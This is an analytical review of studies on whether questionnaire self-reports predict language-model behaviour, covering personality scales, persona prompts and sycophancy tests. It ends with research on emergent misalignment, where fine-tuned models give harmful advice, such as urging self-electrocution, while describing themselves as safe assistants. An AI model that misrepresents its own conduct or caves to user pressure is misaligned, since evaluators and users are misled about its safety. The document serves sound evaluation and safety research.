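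Newer models still give mostly desirable answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human score of 3.18, so it does not simply choose the flattering end of every scale. The desirable scores might also be accurate, since developers train assistants to be careful, calm and pleasant. Checking this requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

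### Comparing questionnaires with probable replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the kinds of reply they are likely to give to everyday requests. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger open-weight model from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They used BFI-44 and BFI-10, which measure the Big Five, and PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, which measure Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism. The number in each name is the number of items. They presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results.

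For the replies, the study used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query comes with five prepared responses, making 520 query-response pairs. The dataset's developers had asked 681 people to rate how similar the responses were to their own thinking and to fill in PVQ-21 and BFI-10. They tagged a response with a value or trait if people who scored high on it tended to identify with the response (a correlation of at least 0.30). This gave 286 value tags and 228 trait tags.

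Song and colleagues did not let the models write replies. They calculated the log-probability that a model assigned to each prepared response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. These numbers are negative, and a response is more probable the closer its total is to zero. The score for a trait or value c is:

score(c) = (1 / |S_c|) Σ_s (1 / |R_c,s|) Σ_r log P(r | s)

S_c is the set of scenarios with at least one response tagged c, and R_c,s is the set of responses tagged c in scenario s. The formula averages within each scenario first and then across scenarios. Suppose only two scenarios have responses tagged as extraverted. One has a single tagged response, with a log-probability of −160. The other has two, at −150 and −190, which average −170. The extraversion score is the average of −160 and −170, which is −165. If openness scores −150, openness ranks above extraversion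 for that model, and only this ranking matters.

The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table below shows the averages over the eight models. The researchers also checked the results using the average log-probability per token instead of the sum (last column).

| Rankings compared | Main scoring | Per-token scoring |
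|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The two questionnaires, BFI-44 and BFI-10, agreed far better with each other than either did with the replies. BFI-10 is a short version of BFI-44, which somewhat inflates their agreement. Even so, most people who rely on these scores would expect them to predict a model's replies better than correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 suggest.

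### How much the method can bear

A rank correlation over five traits is very noisy. There are only 120 possible orders, and two unrelated orders will correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the results for single models look erratic. Agreement between replies and BFI-10 answers ranged from −0.80 for the larger Gemma model to 0.90 for the larger Qwen 2.5. The larger Qwen 3 model's replies matched its BFI-44 answers (0.90) much better than its BFI-10 answers did (0.21).

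Song and colleagues address this by testing all eight models together. For each model, they subtracted the agreement between replies and questionnaires from the agreement between the two questionnaires. They then computed how often an average gap as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each model's difference were random. The probability was 0.004 for values and 0.016 for the Big Five. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the average gap, although models from the same family are not fully independent evidence. The test does not make the figures for individual models more reliable.

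Length is a more difficult problem because every additional token makes a log-probability more negative, so a long response scores lower than a short one that is equally natural word for word. If the extraverted responses in the dataset are longer, every model will appear introverted. Per-token scoring removes most of this penalty. The gap between the two kinds of agreement remained significant under this scoring, so length did not cause it.

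However, agreement on values disappeared after a correction for length, so the little agreement found in the main scoring may have come from the lengths of the prepared responses. The correction also changed the models' rankings of values enough that it is hard to treat either the original or the corrected ranking as a model's real priorities.

The method also scores responses that the model didn't write. If the accountant would reply to an invitation with "No. Busy." and all five prepared responses are warm paragraphs, the scores only show which paragraph is least unlike her. To check how well the prepared responses matched the models' own, the researchers sampled ten replies from each model for every scenario and ranked them with the five prepared ones by log-probability. The highest-ranked prepared response had a median rank of 4 out of 15 and a mean rank of 5.7. If prepared and sampled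 replies were interchangeable, the mean would be about 2.7.

For four of the eight models, a prepared response typically ranked first, but for the other four the best one had a median rank between 9 and 11. The ranking used summed log-probabilities, so a prepared response could rank first just by being shorter than the model's own replies. The check rules out the worst case, in which the prepared responses are wildly improbable for every model, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish how often a model would write anything like them.

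Some of the tags may also be due to chance. With only about 46 people rating each response, a response unrelated to a trait would still reach a correlation of 0.30 about 2% of the time. Across 520 responses and 15 traits and values, chance could account for up to about 160 of the 514 tags. Random tags would make any real agreement between questionnaires and replies look weaker.

Song and colleagues checked whether questionnaire scores and responses are related in people. They assigned the tags using four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. People gave higher ratings to responses that matched their own questionnaire scores. The relationship was statistically significant but tiny, with partial correlations of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits. The dataset therefore contains some signal, but this result gives little reason to expect a strong match in language models. Song and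 colleagues also advise against comparing the sizes of the human and model effects.

### Consistency among items

Individual items give more direct evidence of consistency. Alpha needs many respondents, so Song and colleagues used eta-squared (η²), which works for one model at a time. It is the share of variation in item scores that comes from differences between traits. If the accountant rated every extraversion item 1 and every conscientiousness item 5, η² would be 1. Even random groups of items have slightly different average scores, so the chance level of η² is about 0.09 for BFI-44 and about 0.23 for PVQ-40.

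On the questionnaires, η² averaged 0.49 for BFI-44 and 0.53 for PVQ-40, so most models gave similar ratings to items on the same trait or value. The exceptions were the larger GPT-OSS model, which was close to chance on BFI-44, and the smaller one, which was slightly below chance on PVQ-40. For the prepared replies, η² averaged about 0.02 for traits and 0.04 for values, no better than random grouping, so a model that looked reliably agreeable on the questionnaire did not reliably favour agreeable replies.

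If replies with the same tag scatter as widely as random ones, their average is mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with anything. The weak rank correlations therefore add little evidence beyond this result.

To check that the replies had a structure to find, the researchers applied the same analysis to human ratings of the responses, again using separate raters to assign the tags. For values, η² was 0.084 for the human ratings, compared with 0.022 for the models and 0.023 expected by chance. The models' lack of consistency is therefore evidence about their values. For the Big Five traits, the human result was not significant, so the models' result could simply mean that the dataset measures those traits poorly.

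### Disguising the items

If models answer consistently because they recognise the trait, consistency should fall when the trait is harder to recognise. Models recognise traits much more easily in questionnaire items than in the Value Portrait scenarios. When Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether a given item measured a given trait or value, the average F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the questionnaires but was 0.09 for the scenarios. For example, a typical BFI-44 item on agreeableness mentions "a forgiving nature", while one scenario tagged with agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

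The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of BFI-44 and PVQ-40 without the obvious trait words. For example, "is reserved" became "lets others do most of the talking at gatherings". They kept the answer options and the scoring direction, and gave the new items to all eight models.

On BFI-44, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24 and decreased in every model. On PVQ-40, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but the change was not significant and only five of the eight models showed a decrease. The disguise was also weaker on PVQ-40, since recognition of the values fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, while recognition of the Big Five fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

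This is the best evidence in the study that recognisable wording inflates consistency. It probably overstates the effect, because the rewriting also made the items narrower. "Can be somewhat careless" covers a broad pattern, while its replacement, "sometimes sends the email before noticing the attachment is missing", describes one slip that a careful person might also make. People's answers would probably also agree less across such narrow items, but the researchers did not test the disguised versions on people. The models also remained somewhat consistent, with an η² of 0.24, which is still well above chance, though four of the eight models were individually no longer distinguishable from chance.

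The disguised items also agreed somewhat better with the replies. The average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits. This suggests that evaluators who need a questionnaire would do better with concrete items that avoid obvious trait words, even though these items may have a lower alpha.

Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. On the original PVQ-40 items, tuning raised η² from 0.42 to 0.61 on average, but it made no difference on the disguised items. Tuning also raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. We would expect these results if instruction tuning strengthened social desirability bias. However, four models are too few to be sure, and η² on BFI-44 showed no such pattern.

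### Demographic personas

Researchers who simulate surveys often assign a persona with a single line about age, sex or politics. Song and colleagues tested eight such lines on seven of the models, in opposing pairs: male and female, aged 20 to 39 and over 80, right-wing and left-wing, and below and above university level. A typical prompt was "You are a male. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." They measured how each persona changed a model's ten value scores from its default, and compared those changes with how real people in the same group differ from the average of 37,398 European Social Survey respondents.

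The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average over the eight personas was 0.60 on PVQ-40, 0.47 on PVQ-21 and −0.03 in the replies. On PVQ-40, values ranged from 0.06 for women to 0.95 for young adults. Of 80 individual changes, 62 went in the human direction on PVQ-40 and 40 did in the replies, which is the number expected by chance.

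An evaluator using only the questionnaires would conclude that a one-line prompt gives a model a recognisable demographic persona. Relative to the spread of the value scores, however, the questionnaire changes were more than three times as large as the differences among real people. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that faithful simulated answers must reproduce human variability and the relations between traits, as well as plausible scores. By that standard, even the questionnaire results are only partly successful, because the changes are mostly in the right direction but too large.

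In the replies, the male persona had a similarity of −0.59 with real men, while the female persona had one of 0.62 with real women. The figures for the right-wing and left-wing personas were −0.69 and 0.65. Song and colleagues call this directional incoherence, but their figures for individual values suggest a simpler explanation, that both personas in each pair changed the replies in nearly the same way. The male and female prompts both made replies tagged with benevolence and universalism relatively more probable and those tagged with achievement relatively less so. Their changes have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, and those of the right-wing and left-wing prompts about 0.92. Real men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so a change shared by both personas will move towards one group and away from the other.

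The prompts therefore changed which prepared replies were probable, but in much the same way for every persona, possibly because any instruction to act as a person makes personal, sympathetic replies more likely. Comparing the two personas in each pair with each other would remove this shared change and show whether any persona-specific effect remains.

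## Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Song and colleagues scored prepared replies, which are only a stand-in for behaviour. Other researchers have given models tasks, such as playing a card game, judging a moral dilemma or answering a user's request, and then checked whether the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour.

### Predictive validity and the human baselines

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts something outside the test. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, repeats or raters. A very unreliable score can't predict much, because most of it is noise, but a reliable score may also predict nothing. Suppose the accountant gives "I enjoy office parties" a rating of 1 in all 30 sessions, then accepts every invitation in a simulated week at the office. Her rating is highly reliable, but it failed to predict her behaviour.

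Even in people, personality scores predict specific behaviours poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, whereas a stated intention to do something correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each explains, about 4% and 22%. Whether someone goes to Friday's party is therefore much easier to predict from her stated intention to go than from her extraversion. A weak correlation between a model's traits and its behaviour is not by itself a sign that models differ from people.

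Both baselines describe differences between people. A study of language models can compare different models or runs of one model under slightly different settings, and the two designs can give different answers. For example, a model that describes itself as more cautious than other models might in fact behave more cautiously, even if small changes in its ratings from run to run don't predict changes in its behaviour.

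### Personality questionnaires and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared runs of the same model. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats produced 27 runs per model. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

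- Risk-taking: some of 32 face-down cards add points, while the others subtract points and end the game. The model states how many cards it would turn over.
- Implicit bias: the model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- Honesty: the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates its confidence in that answer again. This gives two scores, one for accurate confidence and one for consistent confidence.
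- Sycophancy: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user has argued for the opposite choice.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task score were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the self-reports may not be pure noise. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that human studies would suggest, close to the 50% expected by chance. For example, higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the smaller models but more in the larger ones. Qwen3-235B was the only model whose links ran in the human direction clearly more often than chance (82%).

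This test made it hard for the questionnaires to predict behaviour. Instruction tuning had reduced the variability of the models' self-reports by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, compared with the untuned versions of six of the models. Such steady ratings leave little variation with which to predict behaviour, even if they look like a firm persona. The questionnaires and tasks also took place in separate sessions that shared only their settings. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model that describes itself as cautious takes fewer risks than one that describes itself as bold.

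Assigning personas avoids the first problem because it creates large differences on purpose. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, or to have strong self-regulation, using three styles of prompt, then tested whether the resulting scores could be used to identify which runs had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by at least 36. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by at most 1.4, and the effect was not significant under every prompt style. Risk-taking never distinguished the self-regulated persona from the default.

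The persona clearly changed the self-reports more than the behaviour. However, Han and colleagues chose sycophancy because it goes together with agreeableness in people, and the two are not the same. An agreeable accountant could stick to her view of a moral dilemma and put it kindly, but a yes-or-no answer can't show the kindness. The experiment would be more convincing with a task closer to the assigned trait, such as turning down a colleague's request.

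The models answered these tasks with a number, a single word, a yes or no, or a list of word pairings rather than free writing, so the mismatch arose between two constrained formats. The gap that Liu and colleagues found between questionnaire ratings and scenario choices was also between two constrained formats. Their largest gap, 47.5 points, was on negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. Models often rated themselves as more impulsive than their choices were, so self-reports are not always the more flattering measure. Such a gap doesn't rule out prediction, because if every model overstated its impulsiveness by the same amount, the questionnaire would still rank them perfectly.

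### Questions written for language models

Human personality traits may be the wrong thing to ask a language model about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about the habits of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with the user. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". There are 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

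Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. It yielded five factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity) covering 100 of the rated statements. The questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or more.

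Contreras measured behaviour by giving the models 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. Each request left room for the relevant behaviour without requiring it. For example, a bold model might answer a request for restaurant recommendations with firm opinions. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 written replies in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on all five factors, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

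Across the 25 models, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Even the top of that interval is below the 0.20 that psychologists expect when they use broad traits to predict specific behaviours in people. Contreras averaged over many replies, which should have made prediction easier than in the human case. The most striking mismatches were in guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

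One objection is that most of the 20 requests give a model no reason to be guarded. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at each factor, the correlation for guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35. But the correlation for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42, and the average over the five factors was 0.01. Each model had only six to nine ratings per factor in this analysis, so neither change is reliable. Settling this objection would take many more requests per factor.

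The two kinds of questionnaire item also gave different results. Contreras compared the models' scores on rated statements with their scores on scenarios about the same habits, such as hedging or apologising. The average correlation was −0.067, so the models' ratings of their own hedging did not predict which ones chose the hedged response. The scenario scores rest on only five items per habit and are probably noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship entirely.

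This makes the main result harder to interpret. If two multiple-choice formats rank the models in unrelated ways, a mismatch between one of them and free writing could come from the rating format rather than from self-description in general. Contreras acknowledges this possibility, but compared only the rated statements with the human ratings. Correlating the scenario scores with the human ratings as well would have helped to settle the question.

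### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Human ratings are noisy too, and noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx is the reliability of the first measure and r_yy the reliability of the second. The denominator is the highest correlation researchers should expect to observe, reached when the two underlying qualities correlate perfectly.

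Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and correlating the half-averages across the 25 models. An average of half the ratings is noisier than an average of the full set, so a standard adjustment converts a correlation of h between the halves into a reliability of 2h / (1 + h) for the full set. For verbosity, the reported reliability of 0.31 implies that the halves correlated at about 0.18.

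The self-reports on verbosity have a reliability of 0.994, so almost all of the noise comes from the human ratings. The ceiling is √(0.994 × 0.31), or about 0.56, which is practically the square root of 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.40. Dividing 0.40 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The results for all five factors were:

| Factor | A high score means the model | Observed correlation | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
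|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

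The correction is most useful for the low correlations, because it shows whether unreliable human ratings could be hiding a stronger relationship. Unreliable ratings don't explain the low correlation between self-reported guardedness and behaviour. Guardedness has the most reliable human ratings of the five, and its corrected correlation is still slightly negative. The raters' scores also agreed fairly well with those of LLM judges, so they were not just noise.

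The 0.71 figure for verbosity is much less certain. With only 25 models, the confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by the ceiling gives −0.32 to 1.25, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliability estimate of 0.31. It would be 0.57 if the true reliability were 0.50, and 0.90 if the true reliability were 0.20.

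Some other support for a link comes from Contreras's comparison of the models on one request at a time, in which verbosity was the only factor with a reliably positive correlation, averaging 0.22. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Its correlation with offers of further help was a little higher (0.35), which fits the items, since many are about unrequested extras rather than length.

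### Asking about specific intentions

Contreras's items are about AI assistants, but most still describe general habits. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the exact behaviour they were going to test. They used the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which people act on intentions, and intentions depend on whether people think well of the act, whether others seem to expect it and whether it feels within their control. While a Big Five item might be about whether the respondent is cautious, an item based on this theory is about whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this particular card game.

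The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task as Han and colleagues. For each task, they wrote two versions of the intention questionnaire, about opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version was about using independent judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain. They ran each version with 27 combinations of settings, which gave about 54 pairs of scores for each model and task. They scored each behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the version used. They never told the models to act consistently with their answers.

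In the first experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. In the second, they were in separate conversations, so the model could not see its questionnaire answers when it acted. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour, where the self-report measure is attitude for the honesty task and intention for the other tasks.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
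|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 without implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues say the 0.40 matches the human baseline. Leaving out implicit bias is defensible, because the theory covers only deliberate behaviour and they had included that task as a control. But the comparison with people is loose, because the human correlation is across individuals and the model's is across runs of the same model.

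The implicit-bias result also has a simpler explanation than the one they prefer, which compares the models to people who show more of a bias when they try to suppress it. The models' word pairings hardly changed between conversations, and most were strongly stereotyped. A model that always endorses the unbiased policy over the quick, intuitive one, and always produces stereotyped pairings, would get a negative correlation under this scoring without trying to suppress anything.

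The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. For the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best trait correlated with behaviour at 0.06 to 0.07. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than chance would usually produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. This supports asking specific questions, but the comparison favoured the intention questionnaires because their two versions presented the model with opposite policies, which can change both the self-report and the behaviour. A Big Five questionnaire mentions no policy, and changing the temperature or the system prompt probably does little to change a model's personality ratings.

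Kocielnik and colleagues argue that unreliable scales don't explain the failure of the Big Five, because average alphas with assigned personas were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people. But the main comparison used varied settings without personas, where average alphas ranged from 0.24 to 0.72, and one model, GPT-4o mini, lowered the lowest figures. Measurement noise may therefore explain some of the weakness, though only a great deal of noise would reduce a strong relationship to 0.07.

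### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

Using a separate session made a large difference for sycophancy. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in both experiments (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour showed almost no correlation (−0.02). The models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement. In a fresh conversation, some of the same models, including Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave in most of the time.

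The questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. If a developer asks a model about sycophancy and tests it for sycophancy in the same conversation, the model may well pass both checks and then give in to real users, who don't ask it about sycophancy first. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for safety tests, and this result supports their advice.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive average correlation in separate conversations. The correlation held up best on the honesty task, falling only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models' honesty scores were also moderately stable between the two experiments (correlation 0.45). Stable behaviour seems necessary for prediction across conversations, because a self-report can't predict something that changes whenever the preceding text does. It isn't sufficient, because behaviour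 in the card game was almost as stable but the intentions barely predicted it.

The researchers then tried to give the models a more stable identity by replacing the varied settings with 30 character descriptions. The self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but their correlation with behaviour did not recover. For sycophancy, it rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and for honesty, it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The nine models without a clearly positive average correlation in separate conversations still lacked one.

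An evaluator who only asked these personas about themselves would see an improvement. The accountant would describe her intentions more consistently across sessions, but her descriptions would not better predict whether she gives in when a client insists on an improper deduction. However, all of the tasks used short exchanges and constrained answers, so the personas may have affected tone or reasoning in ways the scores could not measure.

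### Three explanations of the gap

Zhang and colleagues (2026) report high agreement between self-reports and behaviour. Other comparisons find a gap, for which researchers have offered three main explanations.

One possible explanation is that human traits don't fit language models. A question about enjoying parties has no obvious meaning for software, so the answer could easily predict nothing. Contreras provides the most direct evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because questions about the habits of AI assistants also predicted behaviour poorly. Still, the five factors came from models' self-ratings, and nobody has shown that models' behaviour divides up in the same way. A questionnaire built from observed differences in behaviour would be a stricter test.

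The second explanation is that the questions are too broad. Kocielnik and colleagues' same-conversation results support this, though less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. Song and colleagues also found somewhat better agreement with prepared replies after replacing trait words with concrete actions. But many of Contreras's items are already quite concrete, and in separate conversations even questions about the exact task failed to predict sycophancy and were little help in predicting risk-taking. Specific questions are worth using because they probably help, but they don't solve the problem.

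The third is that training changes how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour to match. Developers train assistants to sound helpful, careful and fair, and a model could learn to describe itself this way without learning to act this way in every setting. This would explain why persona prompts changed self-reports much more than behaviour in both *The Personality Illusion* and the later study by Kocielnik and colleagues, and why models can endorse unbiased sorting but still produce stereotyped word pairings.

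This explanation seems the most plausible of the three, but the evidence for it is indirect. Han and colleagues gave questionnaires to models before and after instruction tuning, but gave the behavioural tasks only to tuned models. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure both self-reports and behaviour at several stages of training and see whether one changes without the other. They would also need to allow for unstable behaviour. If a model gives in to users in one conversation and resists them in the next, no single description of its character will be accurate, however it was trained.

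The answer format does not fully explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour. The gap appears when people rate a model's free writing, but also when the model picks from a list or gives a one-word answer in both tests. Replacing a questionnaire with another constrained test therefore does not guarantee a better prediction. An evaluator who wants to know how a persona behaves with users needs to observe it in the kind of conversation those users will have.

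## How multiple-choice tests can miss a persona

Multiple-choice tests can make a persona look steadier than it is, but they can also miss a persona that users would notice within a few replies. This can happen because no answer option fits the persona, because the persona shows in how the model replies, or because it appears only some of the time.

### What fixed options leave out

Suppose a test asks the accountant how she responds to an invitation to the office party and offers (A) accept and enjoy the evening or (B) decline and go home. If she could write her own reply, she would say she will come for ten minutes to collect the caterer's invoice. Neither option matches that reply. She will probably pick B, and so will a character who is terrified of crowds and one who has a sick child at home. Similarly, some models in Röttger and colleagues' experiment argued both sides, and the Political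 Compass Test had no option for that. Adding options helps only if the test writer can guess what she would have said.

A persona's manner is harder to capture in a list of options. Suppose a client asks whether he can deduct a family holiday as a business expense, and the options are (A) yes and (B) no. Any competent accountant would pick B. In a free-form answer, a curt accountant might write "No. It's a holiday", while a warmer one might sympathise for a paragraph and suggest what the client could claim instead. The two personas differ in agreeableness but get the same multiple-choice score. The test writer could offer both a curt refusal and a kind one, but a model that picks the right tone may not use it in its own writing.

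The last problem is one of sampling. A client sends his receipts late for the third time, and the accountant can (A) send a polite reminder or (B) insult him. Suppose that she has a 10% chance of choosing the insult each time, in either format. An evaluator who records only the more probable letter will always get A. Asking ten times and keeping the majority answer hardly helps, because B would win a majority only about once in 7,000 attempts. But the chance of at least one insult in ten written replies is much higher:

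P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Here p is the chance of an insult in one reply and n is the number of replies. This problem comes from how the evaluator summarises the answers, so reporting the share of B answers over many runs would fix it. However, no summary of the chosen letters can show the model's tone of voice or a response that wasn't among the options.

### Emergent misalignment

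Some of the clearest evidence that multiple-choice questions can miss a persona comes from models that researchers have deliberately made harmful by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Sometimes a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful material starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

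One explanation is that models learn to imitate many personas during initial training, and harmful examples then strengthen a malicious one until it becomes the default. If so, that persona should also appear when the model describes itself.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open-weight model, separately on six harmful datasets. To measure behaviour, they asked 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. An LLM judge rated each written reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and they counted ratings above 3 as harmful. The main results use the most harmful of ten replies to each question.

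They then gave each model 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and asked it to answer with a single letter which system it more closely resembled. One description was of "a cautious AI assistant that prioritises safety and accuracy", and another was of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. The researchers balanced the order of the descriptions, ran each pair ten times and took the majority choice.

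| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful replies (worst of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security | 0% | 97% |
| Legal | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the top row "coherent-persona" models and the other three "inverted-persona" models. An evaluator who saw only the descriptions would have passed the security model, even though it gave harmful replies to more questions than any other model.

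Users would see harmful replies at lower rates than these, which count the worst of ten runs. Weckauff and colleagues show the single-run rates only as bars on a chart, and they are lower for every model. Applying the formula above to the worst-of-ten results gives rough minimum single-run rates of about 10% for insecure code, 30% for security and 22% for legal. These estimates assume that every question is equally likely to draw a harmful reply. If some questions are more provocative than others, the true averages must be higher.

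The free-form test also summarises ten runs by the worst reply, while the multiple-choice test uses the majority choice, which exaggerates the contrast between them. A majority vote could easily hide a 10% tendency to choose the misaligned description, but it probably wouldn't hide a 30% tendency, which should produce a misaligned majority for about seven of the 150 pairs. The vote is therefore a poor explanation for the security model's score of zero.

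### Other evidence from the same models

In at least one test, the inverted-persona models described themselves as less than fully aligned. Weckauff and colleagues also used a self-assessment score from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), which averages four kinds of question, including numerical ratings. The three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. An evaluator who knew the earlier score would have noticed the change, but on their own the new scores look like those of a mostly aligned model.

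In another test, the researchers showed each model its own reply to a question beside one from the original Qwen model, with one reply harmful and the other harmless. They asked the model which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model chose its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial-advice model chose its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but at a rate near or below chance when it was harmless. The other models followed the pattern of their group.

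Weckauff and colleagues call this output recognition, but the two replies always differed in harmfulness, so a model could choose by preferring harmful or harmless replies without recognising its own writing. The result still rules out a missing option as the explanation, because the options included the harmful reply in the model's own words and the insecure-code model usually rejected it.

The model may even have been right to choose the harmless answer. The replies in this test came from a single run, and a model that gives a harmful reply to a question once in ten runs is more likely to give a harmless one. This argument is weaker for the security and legal models, which probably gave harmful replies more often.

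The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The insecure-code, security and legal versions chose the aligned description 99%, 90% and 86% of the time. The other three chose the misaligned one 76% to 95% of the time. The split is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one Qwen model, but two models and six datasets are still a small sample.

Nobody has yet established which properties of the training data cause the split. The financial, medical and sports datasets come from one earlier paper, and the legal and security datasets from another, so any difference between the two sources could be responsible. The format of the prompts might also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts but not their content can greatly change how well the training induces misalignment. It does not test whether format also affects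 self-descriptions.

Weckauff and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found that harmful behaviour and misaligned self-assessment correspond to nearly unrelated patterns. They suggest that this could explain why a model's self-assessment can differ from its behaviour. But they found the same thing in all six models, including the three whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so it can't by itself explain why only some models were inverted.

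### Self-description or answer format?

We can't conclude from this study that the multiple-choice format hid the persona, because the subject changed along with the format, from self-description to conduct. A model that had learned to call itself safe might also do so in a free-form essay. The output-recognition test is closer to a test of conduct, but the model is still predicting what it would do.

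Separating the two explanations would require testing each subject in both formats. Under either explanation, a safety evaluator can't conclude that a model's replies are safe just because it picks the right description of itself.

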